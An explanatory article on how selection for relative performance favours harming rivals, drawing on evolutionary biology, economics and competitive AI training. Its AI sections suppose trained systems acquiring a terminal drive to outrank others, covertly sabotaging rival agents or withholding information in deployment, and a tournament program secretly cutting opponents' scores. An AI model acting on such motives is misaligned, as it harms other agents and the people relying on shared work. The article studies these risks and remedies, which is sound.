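# Selection for relative performance in evolution and in competitive AI training

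## What does it mean to select for relative performance?

Selection for relative performance is any process that keeps or copies the competitors that do better than the rest, regardless of how well they all do overall. Promoting the best salesperson in an office is an example, whereas a fixed commission on every sale rewards salespeople whatever their colleagues sell. The difference matters to evolutionary biologists because an organism can sometimes leave more descendants by harming a rival than by improving its own condition. Economists find the same problem in workplaces and elections. It arises in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train some systems by making them compete. It is still unknown whether such training could produce a system that wants to outrank others as an end in itself.

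### Copying in proportion to success

Organisms differ in traits that they pass on, and natural selection makes a trait more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than others do. The *fitness* of a trait is the expected number of copies, or surviving offspring, that its carrier leaves in the next generation. A programmer can set up much the same process on a computer by running a hundred slightly different programs, scoring them, deleting the worst and replacing them with altered copies of the best.

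Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes evolution and AI training in the same mathematical form. A type's share of the population in the next round equals its current share multiplied by its relative fitness, which is its performance divided by the population average. A type with a relative fitness of 1.2 increases its share by a fifth, a type at 1 keeps its share, and a type below 1 loses share, even if it performs very well by some outside standard. Frank offers this as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so the shared form is not evidence that evolution and AI training produce similar motives.

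Much AI training adjusts a single program instead of breeding a population. In *reinforcement learning*, this program, called the agent, tries actions and receives a number, the reward. The reward might be points in a game, a human's approval, or a win. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal settings, or parameters, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Frank's equation covers this case too, with small adjustments to one set of parameters replacing shifts in the population shares of many sets. Many of these algorithms also subtract an average from the reward, so an action counts as good only when it beats the agent's usual result.

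### When harming a rival pays

All selection involves comparison, but not all selection rewards harming others. A small example shows what other conditions are needed for harm to be rewarded.

Two plants share a pot that has room for ten seedlings next year. One drops 30 seeds and the other 20, and chance decides which seeds take root, so on average six seedlings come from the first plant and four from the second. Doubling both crops would not change these averages. If the first plant leaks a poison that destroys 6 of its own seeds and 12 of its neighbour's, the crops fall to 24 and 8. The first plant then has fewer seeds than before, but its average rises to 7.5 seedlings.

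The first plant's *absolute payoff*, what it obtains regardless of what others obtain, fell from 30 seeds to 24. Its *relative payoff*, its own payoff minus the average payoff of its competitors, rose from 10 to 16. That rise helped the plant because space in the pot is short, so success depends on how many seeds it has relative to its competitors, and because the poison could reach the seeds competing with its own. If the pot had room for every seed, or if the poison killed only seeds bound for another pot, the plant would lose six seeds and gain nothing.

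So harm of this kind helps an agent only if its success depends on a comparison with others and it can change their scores. Sprinters in separate lanes meet the first condition but not the second: a runner who clocks 10.9 seconds against a rival's 10.8 can only try to run faster. Wrestlers meet both conditions. Fruit pickers who earn a fixed sum per basket meet only the second, because one could kick over another's basket but would earn nothing by doing so.

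The two conditions apply to harm whose only benefit to the one who inflicts it is the rival's loss. They aren't needed to explain theft, because a thief gains under any scoring system. Even when both conditions hold, harming a rival may set the attacker back more than it helps, and the benefit of harming any one rival shrinks as the number of rivals grows.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a case closer to AI in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. People submit programs to a tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. In Oesterheld's version, a program can occasionally take 100 points away from its opponent without losing any itself or being detected. If the organisers pay entrants by the point, doing this gains them nothing.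 If the organisers reward the top of the table, it always helps, even if the program must give up a few points of its own to do it. For example, a program with 300 points can overtake an opponent with 350 by reducing the opponent's score to 250.

Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups, have each program play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. No program can then affect the score of any program it has to beat. The drawback is that each program meets about half as many opponents, so the results give less information about how good it is.

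Economists model the same choice as a contest. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey models in which each contestant can spend resources on effort to raise its own performance or on sabotage to lower a rival's. The expected payoff is the loser's prize, plus the probability of winning times the gap between the two prizes, minus the cost of both activities. The contestants' probabilities of winning sum to one, so lowering a rival's chance raises someone else's. One of the survey's examples is Microsoft's former practice of grading employees against one another. An engineer there said that some colleagues openly sabotaged other people's work and that some withheld information to keep others from rising in the rankings. This is a single insider's account, but the formula predicts such behaviour wherever sabotage is feasible and costs little.

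### Four meanings of spite

In ordinary speech, people might call the poison, the tournament move and the withheld information all spite. The word can mean at least four different things, and arguments about competition and motive go wrong when people switch between those meanings.

*Harming*, the broadest term, covers any behaviour that lowers another's payoff or fitness, whatever its effect on the actor. It includes all the cases above.

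*Spite in the strict sense*, as biologists define it, is much rarer. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social behaviour by its effect on the actor and on the recipient. Behaviour is mutually beneficial if both gain, selfish if only the actor gains, altruistic if only the recipient gains, and spiteful if both lose. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, stress that gain and loss mean lifetime effects on the absolute number of surviving offspring, not how the actor fares compared with its neighbours. By that test the poisonous plant is selfish, because it gained seedlings even though it lost seeds.

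*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) argues that biologists have confused the two. Male fig wasps fight over females inside a fig, and they fight much harder when there are few males. Some researchers have cited this as possible spite. Patel and colleagues reply that if the males attack without regard to kinship, the likelier explanation is that a fighter gains from having fewer competitors, which makes the fighting an extreme form of selfishness. Strict spite requires the harm to fall on individuals less genetically similar to the actor than those who benefit. The dispute is partly about which effects to count. D. B. Krupp has proposed classifying a harmful act by its immediate effects, in which case the poison would count as spite. Patel and colleagues prefer total effects because these separate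 harm that evolves through a benefit to the actor from harm that evolves through a benefit to its relatives. That distinction seems more useful for explaining why a behaviour spreads.

A *spiteful preference* is the economist's notion, and fitness does not come into it. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, supposes that people care about their own payoff plus some weight times the other person's. In the simplest version,

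utility = own payoff + *a* × other's payoff,

where *a* lies between −1 and 1. A positive *a* makes a player altruistic, zero makes the player selfish, and a negative *a* makes the player spiteful. Part of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders often turn down low offers, which costs them money and costs the proposer more. A purely selfish player would take the offer. Levine found that a fixed weight could not account for the data, and so let the weight also depend on how altruistic or spiteful the opponent seems. He set aside the question of why people should have such preferences at all, and suggested that evolution might supply an answer.

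*Rank-seeking* is the desire to stand above others. It resembles a spiteful preference while the agent is behind but not once the agent is ahead, because a rank-seeker with a safe lead gains nothing more from the rival's misfortune. Economists can partly capture this by letting the weight vary. The model in *Understanding Social Preferences* uses one weight when the other person is ahead and another when she is behind. A rank-seeker's weight would be clearly negative in the first case and close to zero in the second.

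Experiments do not always separate spite from rank-seeking. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes punishment, where harm is a means of changing someone's future behaviour, from spite, where harm is the end. It illustrates the difference with two animal studies. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food after a theft, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more, however the partner had come by it, and the paper calls this spite. But an animal that acts only when its partner has more could equally be objecting to its own position, which would be closer to rank-seeking.

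### Effects and motives

Biologists, then, mostly classify a behaviour by its effect on fitness, and economists by what the agent wants. Neither classification determines the other. A wasp that kills its rivals may have no preferences in the economist's sense, and a person with a strongly negative *a* may never get the chance to harm anyone.

West and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of explanation. A *proximate* explanation gives the mechanism behind a behaviour, and an *ultimate* explanation gives the fitness advantage that made the behaviour spread. For example, black-headed gulls clear broken eggshells out of their nests. The proximate explanation is that they tend to remove objects that are egg-coloured, frilly-edged and very light. The ultimate explanation is that a nest without shells is harder for predators to spot from the air, though the gulls need not know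 anything about predators. In humans, punishing people who fail to cooperate activates a brain region that researchers associate with reward, so people apparently punish because it satisfies them. This is a proximate explanation, and it leaves open why brains evolved to work that way.

### Winning for the prize and paying to win

Philosophers and AI researchers also distinguish an agent's *terminal* goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its *instrumental* goals, which it wants for what they help to achieve. Winning is instrumental for an agent that wins in order to collect a prize, but terminal for one that would pay money just to win.

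Suppose an agent has one rival and three things it can do.

| What the agent does | Agent's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the rival alone | 10 | 12 |
| Hinders the rival | 8 | 5 |
| Ruins the rival | 7 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff leaves the rival alone, because that earns it 10, compared with 8 for hindering the rival and 7 for ruining it. A rank-seeker, which wants first to be ahead and then to have as much as possible, hinders the rival. That puts it ahead by 8 to 5, and ruining the rival would lower its own payoff by another point without improving its rank. A spiteful agent that puts a weight of −½ on the rival's payoff ruins the rival, because 7 − 0 is more than 8 − 2.5 for hindering it or 10 − 6 for leaving it alone.

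If the situation becomes a contest, with a prize of 100 for finishing ahead and a rule against ruining anyone, all three agents hinder the rival, and an observer who saw only the contest could not tell them apart. Without the prize, the first agent goes back to leaving the rival alone, while the other two keep hindering it, giving up two points each time. If ruin is allowed again, those two also behave differently from each other. Real agents may not fit these types so neatly. A trained system could hinder rivals out of something like habit, much as the gull clears its nest, without having a goal of winning.

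AI training looks much like the contest with the prize in place. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how to work out what such training favours. One identifies the actions that a pattern of thought inside the system would lead to, then asks how far those actions help the pattern keep its influence over the system's behaviour. Two patterns that lead to the same actions do equally well by this measure, so wanting the prize and wanting to win would be equally fit as long as every win in training brings the prize.

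The prize-seeker and the rank-seeker could behave differently in *deployment*, when people put the finished system to use. If the system shares a job with other AI systems and nobody keeps score, only the rank-seeker still has a reason to hold the others back. It might withhold information, as the Microsoft employees did, even with no bonus to gain. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment", depending on the motive behind it.

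Selection for relative performance matters more where systems can seriously damage one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, which excludes harm inflicted for instrumental reasons. An agent with this preference minds a destructive conflict less, because it values the other side's losses, and so has less reason to settle. The paper also warns that if developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chance of being kept by harming the others, and may come to value the harm itself. It identifies excessive concern for status as a separate trait that could also make conflict worse.

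It is harder to say whether training produces either trait. If every win brings a prize, a contest gives no evidence about which motive is at work, so the answer depends on other things, such as which motive a learning system picks up more easily and whether its training ever included a win without a prize. The follow-up essay adds that the behavioural selection model leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which might change them.

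## Why does a small population reward harming rivals?

The poisonous plant in the pot had only one neighbour, and harming one rival helps less when there are many. Biologists took some time to include this effect in their models, because their standard test of whether a behaviour can persist assumes an infinitely large population.

### Stability in an infinite population

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the test in the 1970s. Suppose that everyone in a population follows strategy X, and that a few mutants appear who follow another strategy, A. If the mutants do worse than the residents whatever A is, they die out, and X is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. Write w(A|X) for the payoff to an A-player who meets an X-player, and likewise for the other pairings. As Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, sets out the criteria, X is stable if for every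 alternative A

1. w(A|X) ≤ w(X|X), and
2. if those two are equal, w(X|A) > w(A|A).

Nearly everyone a mutant meets is an X-player, so the first condition compares how well A and X do against X. If they do equally well, the second condition compares how well they do against the rare A-player.

Assuming an infinite population means that mutants and residents face exactly the same mix of opponents, and that mutants make up practically none of that mix. The first condition therefore leaves out w(X|A), a resident's payoff from meeting a mutant. A mutant could ruin everyone it met without changing the residents' average payoff, because there are infinitely many residents. Harm to others can matter only as a tie-breaker. An ESS in this sense is also always a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy.

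### One mutant among N

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, dropped the assumption. Take a population of N individuals in which each one plays against all the others, and let one of them be a mutant. The mutant can't meet itself, so all its N − 1 opponents are X-players and it averages w(A|X). Each X-player meets N − 2 other X-players and the mutant, and averages

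[(N − 2) × w(X|X) + w(X|A)] / (N − 1).

X is a *finite-population evolutionarily stable strategy* if no single mutant of any type can beat this average.

A little rearranging turns this into a rule about harm. Before the mutant appeared, everyone earned w(X|X). Let c be what the mutant gives up by switching to A, which is w(X|X) − w(A|X). Let d be what an X-player loses when it meets the mutant instead of another X-player, which is w(X|X) − w(X|A). Each X-player has that bad meeting once in N − 1 contests, so its average falls by d/(N − 1), and the rivals' averages fall by d in total. The mutant comes out ahead when

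d/(N − 1) > c.

The same rule covers games that the whole population plays together, such as competition in a single market. If everyone starts with equal payoffs, and one individual lowers its own payoff by c and the others' total payoff by d, the average rival loses d/(N − 1). As Ania (2005) points out in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, the test for a Nash equilibrium compares a player's payoff before and after it changes strategy, whereas Schaffer's test compares the mutant with the others after the change, when all of them may be worse off.

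Suppose an act loses the actor 1 point and its rivals 3 points in total. In a population of three, the two rivals lose 1.5 points each on average, so the actor gains half a point relative to them. In a population of four, the rivals lose 1 point each on average, the same as the actor. In a population of five, they lose only 0.75 points each on average, so the actor falls behind.

The *spite effect* is the spread of behaviour that lowers the actor's payoff but lowers its rivals' payoffs more. Schaffer found that it grows stronger as the population shrinks. Biologists disagree about whether it is spite in the strict sense.

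It can defeat a strategy that looks unbeatable. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, give this example, in which the numbers are the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays A | 4 | 1 |
| Plays B | 2 | 0 |

A player earns more with A whatever the opponent does. But when an A-player meets a B-player, the B-player gets 2 and the A-player gets only 1. B is therefore the only stable strategy in a population of two, even though two B-players earn nothing and two A-players would earn 4 each. Against an A-player, switching from A to B lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and the opponent's by 3. By the rule, selection favors the switch only if 3/(N − 1) is greater than 2, which is true only when N = 2. In a population of three, a lone B-player averages 2 while the A-players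 average 2.5.

In other games the effect fades more slowly as the population grows. In the hawk–dove game, two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, two doves share it equally, and two hawks fight until one wins V and the other loses C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. If C is twice V, the stable behaviour in an infinite population is to play hawk half the time. Schaffer's condition raises that to about 51% in a population of 100, 62.5% in a population of 10 and 100% in a population of four.

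Neill describes an exception in which the correction never disappears. If the harmful act doesn't lower the actor's own payoff (c = 0), any d above zero is enough, however large N is. In Neill's example, X-players earn 2 from each other and 0 from a mutant, while a mutant earns 2 from X-players and −1 from other mutants. X passes Maynard Smith's test because mutants do so badly against each other. But in a population of 1,000, a lone mutant averages 2 and the X-players average about 1.998, so the mutants should increase until there are three of them.

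Neill's analysis leaves out chance, which in a real population would often outweigh an advantage as small as 0.002. Still, a small foothold can matter. Neill constructs a second mutant that does extremely well alongside the first, and together they replace X, even though X would have kept either mutant rare without the other.

### Two firms in one market

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms are large enough to affect the market, those that maximise profit are not always the most likely to survive. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it damages its profit-maximising competitors more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. This is an exception to the economist Milton Friedman's suggestion that firms survive by maximising profit.

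Schaffer's case was a *Cournot* market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose there are two firms, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If one firm makes 4 units, the other earns x(8 − x) from making x units, which is highest when x is 4. Both firms making 4 units is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

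Now one firm raises its output to 6. Total output is 10, the price drops to 2, and the firm earns 12 while its rival earns 8. The firm's profit has fallen by 4 and its rival's by 8. Because there is only one rival, the average rival profit also falls by 8, which puts the firm 4 ahead.

No other output would put it further ahead. If the firm makes x and its rival makes y, both sell at the same price, so the difference between their earnings is

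(12 − x − y)(x − y) = (12x − x²) − (12y − y²).

The firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest when x is 6. The rival's choice affects only the second bracket, so a firm that wanted to maximise its relative payoff could choose 6 without knowing the rival's plans. If both firms do this, total output is 12, the price is zero and both earn nothing. Either could go back to 4 and earn 8, but its rival would then earn 12.

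Customers benefit greatly when the two firms make six units each. Economists call this the competitive or *Walrasian* outcome, in which the price equals the cost of making one more unit, here zero. Firms normally reach this outcome when each is too small to influence the price. In Schaffer's model, two large firms reach it because each can harm the other.

In any symmetric two-player game, subtracting the opponent's payoff from each player's own, as in this example, gives a *relative-payoff game*. This is always a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, even if the original game offered room for cooperation. Schaffer observed that, in a population of two, the stable strategies of the original game are exactly those that can't lose the relative-payoff game. Building on this, Duersch and colleagues prove that a game with finitely many strategies has a stable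 one unless its relative version works like rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to some other choice. They also find that the formula splits into two separate brackets, as it does here, in many textbook games, including models of arms races, public goods and shared natural resources. The best way to get ahead in these games is therefore the same whatever the opponent does.

Ania shows that the original game and its relative version lead to the same behaviour when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, because any points a player gives up go to its rivals. The two versions also lead to the same behaviour when any change of strategy affects the player who makes it more than it affects any single rival. This second case follows from the rule for harm, because if every rival loses less than c, their average loss is also less than c.

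### Harm that reaches everyone

In the pairwise contests, the total harm d stayed the same as the population grew, so dividing it by N − 1 made it negligible. In a shared market, a fall in price harms every seller, so d grows with the number of rivals, which cancels the division by N − 1.

A team game in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) shows this most clearly. The member who works least limits what the team can produce. Suppose each member receives 2 points per unit of the lowest effort in the team and loses 1 point per unit of its own effort. If all of them put in 5 units, each earns 5 points. If one drops to 4 units, that member earns 4 points and each of the others earns 3. That member is 1 point worse off than before and each teammate is 2 points worse off, whatever the team's size. Any level of effort that all members share is a Nash equilibrium,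 but only zero effort is stable.

The Cournot market behaves in a similar way. Every firm gets the same price per unit, so as long as the price is above the cost of production, a firm that produces slightly more than the others earns more than they do. At the competitive output, each firm produces the amount that earns the most at the current price. This output is stable for any number of firms. If one firm produces more, it would earn no more than the others even at the old price, and the extra output lowers the price, which hurts it most because it has the most to sell. It therefore earns less than the others. If it produces less instead, the price rises and the others gain more because they have more to sell.

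Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove a general version of this. It applies to games in which a player's payoff depends on its own choice and a total to which everyone contributes, and in which the incentive to raise one's contribution weakens as the total rises. In these games, behaving as if one were too small to affect the total is evolutionarily stable. It is stable because players do affect the total, and when a player ignores its effect, the resulting change hurts the others more than it hurts that player.

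The gap between stable behaviour and the Nash equilibrium may still close as numbers grow, but for a different reason. In the market where the price is 12 minus total output, two firms each produce 6 under stable behaviour and 4 at the Nash equilibrium. With three firms the outputs are 4 and 3, and with eleven they are about 1.09 and 1. The stable price stays at zero, and the Nash price falls towards it because more firms mean more competition, even when each one maximises only its own profit.

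Contests for a prize follow the same pattern. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two contestants would spend 25 each at the Nash equilibrium but 50 each under the stable strategy. With ten contestants, the figures are 9 and 10. In both cases, total spending under the stable strategy equals the value of the prize.

### Copying the most successful firm

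A stable strategy resists mutants once everyone has adopted it, but a population may never reach it. To address this, Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, modelled firms that know only what every firm produced and earned in the last round. They tend to copy the most successful firm and occasionally try an output at random. If these random experiments are rare enough, all the firms spend nearly all their time at the competitive output in the long run.

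Suppose both firms in the two-firm market make 4 units and earn 16 each. One tries 5, the price drops to 3, and it earns 15 to the other's 12. The other firm copies it, and now both earn 10. Then one tries 6 and earns 6 to the other's 5. The other copies it again, and both earn nothing. If one of them now tries 5, it earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so it goes back to 6. The firms need not want to harm each other for this to happen, because each copies the output that earned more than its own, even though that output has just lowered both firms' profits.

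*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the theorem to other games with a shared total and explains why it holds. One well-chosen experiment can move the firms from any other common output to the competitive one, but moving them away from it takes more than one.

The theorem's result depends on what firms remember and how they compete. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, found that if firms remember even one earlier round, they can end up at any output between the Nash and competitive levels. That makes sense, because a firm that remembers earning 16 can compare its current profit with that as well as with its rival's. Ania studied firms that set prices and sell to customers who buy only from the cheapest firm. In that setting, copying the most profitable firm never lowers the copier's own profit. In one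 of Ania's two-firm examples, any shared price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, and the only stable price is 3.33, at which both firms make money.

*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) identifies another weakness and tests it on people. If one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs than the others, it can remain the most profitable after moving to a worse output, and the others will copy it. With a fine enough range of outputs to choose from, the firms should then keep moving among all of them. In the experiment, groups of three people played a Cournot game for 60 rounds and chose outputs between 20 and 40. The Nash output was 30, and at 40 each the price fell to zero. The players did not know how the game calculated their earnings, but after each round they saw what the other two had chosen and earned. Their most common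 choice was 40, and profits were about 40% below the Nash level. Giving one player a bonus of 50 points a round should have disrupted this pattern, but it made no significant difference.

Players who know so little have few alternatives to copying. But Apesteguia and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people had enough information to work out their best response. People played close to the Nash equilibrium when they had only that information, and competed harder when they could also see how their rivals were doing. Imitation may not last, however. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that people were drawn to it at first but later learned to abandon it.

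### Comparison with one opponent at a time

Unlike in the cases so far, an individual can be compared with a single rival even when the population is large. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models an infinite population in which individuals meet in random pairs, and after each meeting the less successful one may switch to the other's type. In the standard model, success means the average payoff of a type across the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz let it depend partly on what the two individuals got from that one meeting. A number α sets the mixture, from 0, where only the population average counts, to 1, where only the meeting counts.

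The effect is the same as replacing every payoff in the standard model with

own payoff − α × opponent's payoff.

This is Levine's formula for a spiteful player, with a weight of −α, but here the weight describes how selection works, whether or not the individuals want anything.

Schaffer's condition for pairwise contests has the same form as this formula, with α equal to 1/(N − 1). An infinite population with an α of 0.1 therefore favours a harmful mutant as much as a population of eleven in which only averages count.

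Morgan and Steiglitz ran simulations of the hawk–dove game with 1,000 individuals, a resource worth 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6. With α at 0, the population settled at 667 hawks. With α at 0.1, it settled at 815, and at 0.2 and 0.4 the doves disappeared.

With α at 1, a rare mutant can spread through a huge population by harming others, even though it meets almost none of them, because it needs to outdo only each individual it meets. Suppose hawks and doves compete for a resource worth 1 point, and a fight does 2 points of damage. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 1 point, the dove gets nothing, and the dove may turn into a hawk. When two hawks meet, each loses half a point and neither changes. Once hawks are in the majority, they do worse on average than doves, yet their numbers keep growing until no doves are left. Everyone then loses half a point per meeting, whereas in a population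 of doves everyone would gain half a point.

Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, because an animal's success against the population at large usually matters too. When α is small, the proportion of hawks rises by a fraction of about 2α, so an α of 0.02 would raise it from 50% to 52%. They suggest looking for larger effects in species where one-on-one encounters largely decide which animals survive.

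## Does local competition produce real spite?

Most animals compete with whoever lives nearby rather than with their whole species. Even a member of a huge species may therefore have only a handful of rivals, and harming them could bring the same advantage as it can in a small population. Since the 1970s, biologists have disagreed about whether such harm is spite in the strict sense, which leaves both the actor and the victim with fewer surviving offspring. The answer depends on who benefits when a rival is harmed.

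### Hamilton's rule and negative relatedness

Strict spite is puzzling because a behaviour that costs its carriers offspring ought to die out. Hamilton solved the same puzzle for altruism in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier give up offspring can still spread if the behaviour gives enough extra offspring to others who carry copies of the gene. According to *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours a behaviour when

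R × B > C,

where C is what the actor loses and B is what the recipient gains, both in surviving offspring, and R is the *relatedness* of the recipient to the actor. As Hamilton put it, a relative must gain more than 1/R units of fitness for every unit the altruist loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so a sibling must gain more than two.

For a harmful act B is negative, so the rule can hold at a cost to the actor only if R is negative too. That is impossible if R is the probability that two relatives share a gene, which is how many biologists read it. In 1970, after discussions with the theorist George Price, Hamilton treated relatedness as a comparison instead. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains the idea through gene frequencies. Relatedness is positive if the recipient carries the actor's genes more often than the average member of the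 population, zero if equally often, and negative if less often. In symbols,

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄),

where Q is the probability that the recipient shares a given gene with the actor, and Q̄ is the average of that probability over the population. If Q is 0.2 and the average is 0.4, R is −⅓. It is then worth losing up to two offspring to deprive that recipient of six.

In a small population, this comparison gives everyone else a negative relatedness to the actor. The actor is part of the population and shares all its genes with itself. Its relatedness to the population as a whole must be zero, so if R is its average relatedness to the others,

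1/N + R × (N − 1)/N = 0, which gives R = −1/(N − 1).

With this value, Hamilton's rule for an act that reduces the others' offspring by D in total becomes D/(N − 1) > C, which is Schaffer's condition derived from genetics.

Hamilton concluded that selection could favour indiscriminate spite in very small populations. The biologists Alan Grafen, Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker made similar predictions, as did the philosophers Rory Smead and Patrick Forber much later. Hamilton doubted that such spite mattered in nature, because a population that small would already be in danger of extinction, and he compared it to a "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

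### Relatives who stay together also compete

Work on altruism suggested that the relevant population might be much smaller than the species. Animals that settle near their birthplace compete with relatives for places to live and breed, so they may not evolve to help their neighbours as much as their relatedness would suggest.

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how these two effects balance. In the simplest version of the model, females reproduce asexually on patches that each have room for N breeders. By helping, a female loses c offspring and adds b offspring across the patch, some of them her own. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays with probability s or leaves for a distant patch, and the daughters on each patch compete for its N places.

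The extra daughters who stay at home take places from others, many of whom are also the helper's relatives. If R is the helper's relatedness to a random newborn on the patch, the full effect on the helper's genes is

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

The last term is the loss from crowding. It contains s twice because crowding hurts the helper's relatives only if the extra daughters stay and the daughters they displace are natives too.

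Suppose each patch has five breeders and half the daughters stay. Then R is ¼. Helping would spread without crowding if b were more than 4 times c, but crowding raises the threshold to 5 times c, so the helper's own fifth of the benefit must exceed c. The threshold would be the same if every daughter left and the breeders on a patch were unrelated. Taylor proved that crowding exactly cancels the effect of relatedness for any patch size and any rate of dispersal.

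The outcome depends on timing, though. Taylor found that altruism can evolve if young animals help each other just before they disperse, because they then take the benefit elsewhere instead of crowding their relatives at home.

Queller (1994), in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations*, showed that Hamilton's rule still works under local competition if one measures relatedness against the local competitors instead of the whole species. A neighbour who is a cousin has positive relatedness when measured against the species, but zero relatedness when measured against local competitors who are all cousins too.

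### How local is the competition?

The same change of reference group can make relatedness strongly negative even when the species is large. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argued on these grounds that Hamilton had dismissed spite too quickly. He was right to restrict spite to tiny populations, but the relevant population is the set of individuals who actually compete, which can be very small.

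They used a number *a* for the share of competition that is local, from 0, where an individual competes with the whole species, to 1, where it competes only within its group. As Gardner sets out the model, fitness is

own success / [*a* × local average + (1 − *a*) × global average].

Suppose everyone lives in groups of four and has a success of 10. One individual gives up 1 point to reduce the success of each of its three companions by 2. It now has 9, they have 8 each, and the group's average is 8.25. If competition is global, its fitness is 9/10, down from 1, and the behaviour dies out. If competition is entirely local, its fitness is 9/8.25, or about 1.09, and the behaviour spreads. The behaviour breaks even when about 57% of competition is local.

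An altruist, by contrast, does worse than its companions, but its group may do better than other groups. That advantage affects selection only if the groups compete with each other.

Harm becomes more profitable still if individuals can spare their relatives. Gardner gives a formula for the case, such as bacteria whose toxins kill only unrelated strains, where a fraction *k* of a group are genetically identical to the actor and the rest are unrelated to it. The actor's relatedness to its victims is then

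R = −*ak* / (1 − *ak*).

R is zero if no competition is local. When half the group are kin, R is −⅓ if half the competition is local and −1 if all of it is. Spite should be most common at intermediate levels of kinship, because an actor with hardly any kin nearby has few relatives to benefit, and one surrounded by kin has few non-relatives to harm.

### Where the freed places go

The individual that harmed its three companions gave up a tenth of its success, but its fitness rose under fully local competition. In 1982 Robert Boyd suggested that much supposed spite is selfish because the actor benefits from weaker competition. Gardner and West rejected this, arguing that the negative relatedness already included the weaker competition. West later came close to Boyd's view in the 2020 paper he co-wrote on selfishness and spite.

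In that paper, Patel and colleagues count only offspring that survive to adulthood and track who gains each place that the harm frees. For example, five plants might share a pot with room for 50 seedlings. Each drops 20 seeds, so each would have 10 seedlings on average. One plant then loses 2 of its own seeds by making a poison that destroys 18 of one neighbour's, which leaves 80 seeds competing for the 50 places.

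| | Seeds left | Expected seedlings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | 18 | 11.25 | +1.25 |
| Victim | 2 | 1.25 | −8.75 |
| Three bystanders together | 60 | 37.5 | +7.5 |

The changes add up to zero because the pot still holds 50 seedlings. Patel and colleagues write this as

−C + B₁ + B₂ = 0,

where −C is the change for the actor, B₁ the change for the victims and B₂ the change for the bystanders. To find out whether the poison gene spreads, they weight each change by genetic similarity to the actor, using Q₁ for the victims and Q₂ for the bystanders. The gene spreads if

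−C + B₁Q₁ + B₂Q₂ > 0.

Since B₂ must equal C − B₁, one can remove it and rearrange:

−C + [(Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂)] × B₁ > 0.

This is Hamilton's rule again, with the expression in square brackets as the relatedness. That expression compares the victims with the bystanders and leaves the actor out of the comparison.

If the poison hits a neighbour at random, the victim is on average as similar to the poisoner as the bystanders are. Q₁ then equals Q₂, so relatedness is zero and the gene can spread only if −C is positive, meaning that the poisoner itself gains surviving offspring. Here it gains 1.25, so the poisoning is selfish.

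A poison could be truly spiteful if the poisoner had to give up more seeds to make it. Suppose the poisoner gives up 6 seeds and destroys 14 of the victim's. There are still 80 seeds left, but now the poisoner loses 1.25 seedlings, the victim loses 6.25 and the bystanders gain 7.5. If the victims are random, the gene dies out. But suppose the poison hits only unrelated plants, and the bystanders share the poisoner's genes with probability ¼. Relatedness to the victim is then −⅓, and the benefit through relatives is about 2.1 seedlings. This is more than the 1.25 the poisoner loses, so the gene spreads.

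Patel and colleagues trace the older prediction of indiscriminate spite to a different way of dividing up the same total. Hamilton and others had counted the actor among those who benefit from weaker competition. The average similarity of the beneficiaries to the actor is then

Q̄ = 1/N + Q₁ × (N − 1)/N,

where the first term is the actor's similarity to itself. Measuring relatedness to the victims against this average gives −1/(N − 1), whatever the value of Q₁.

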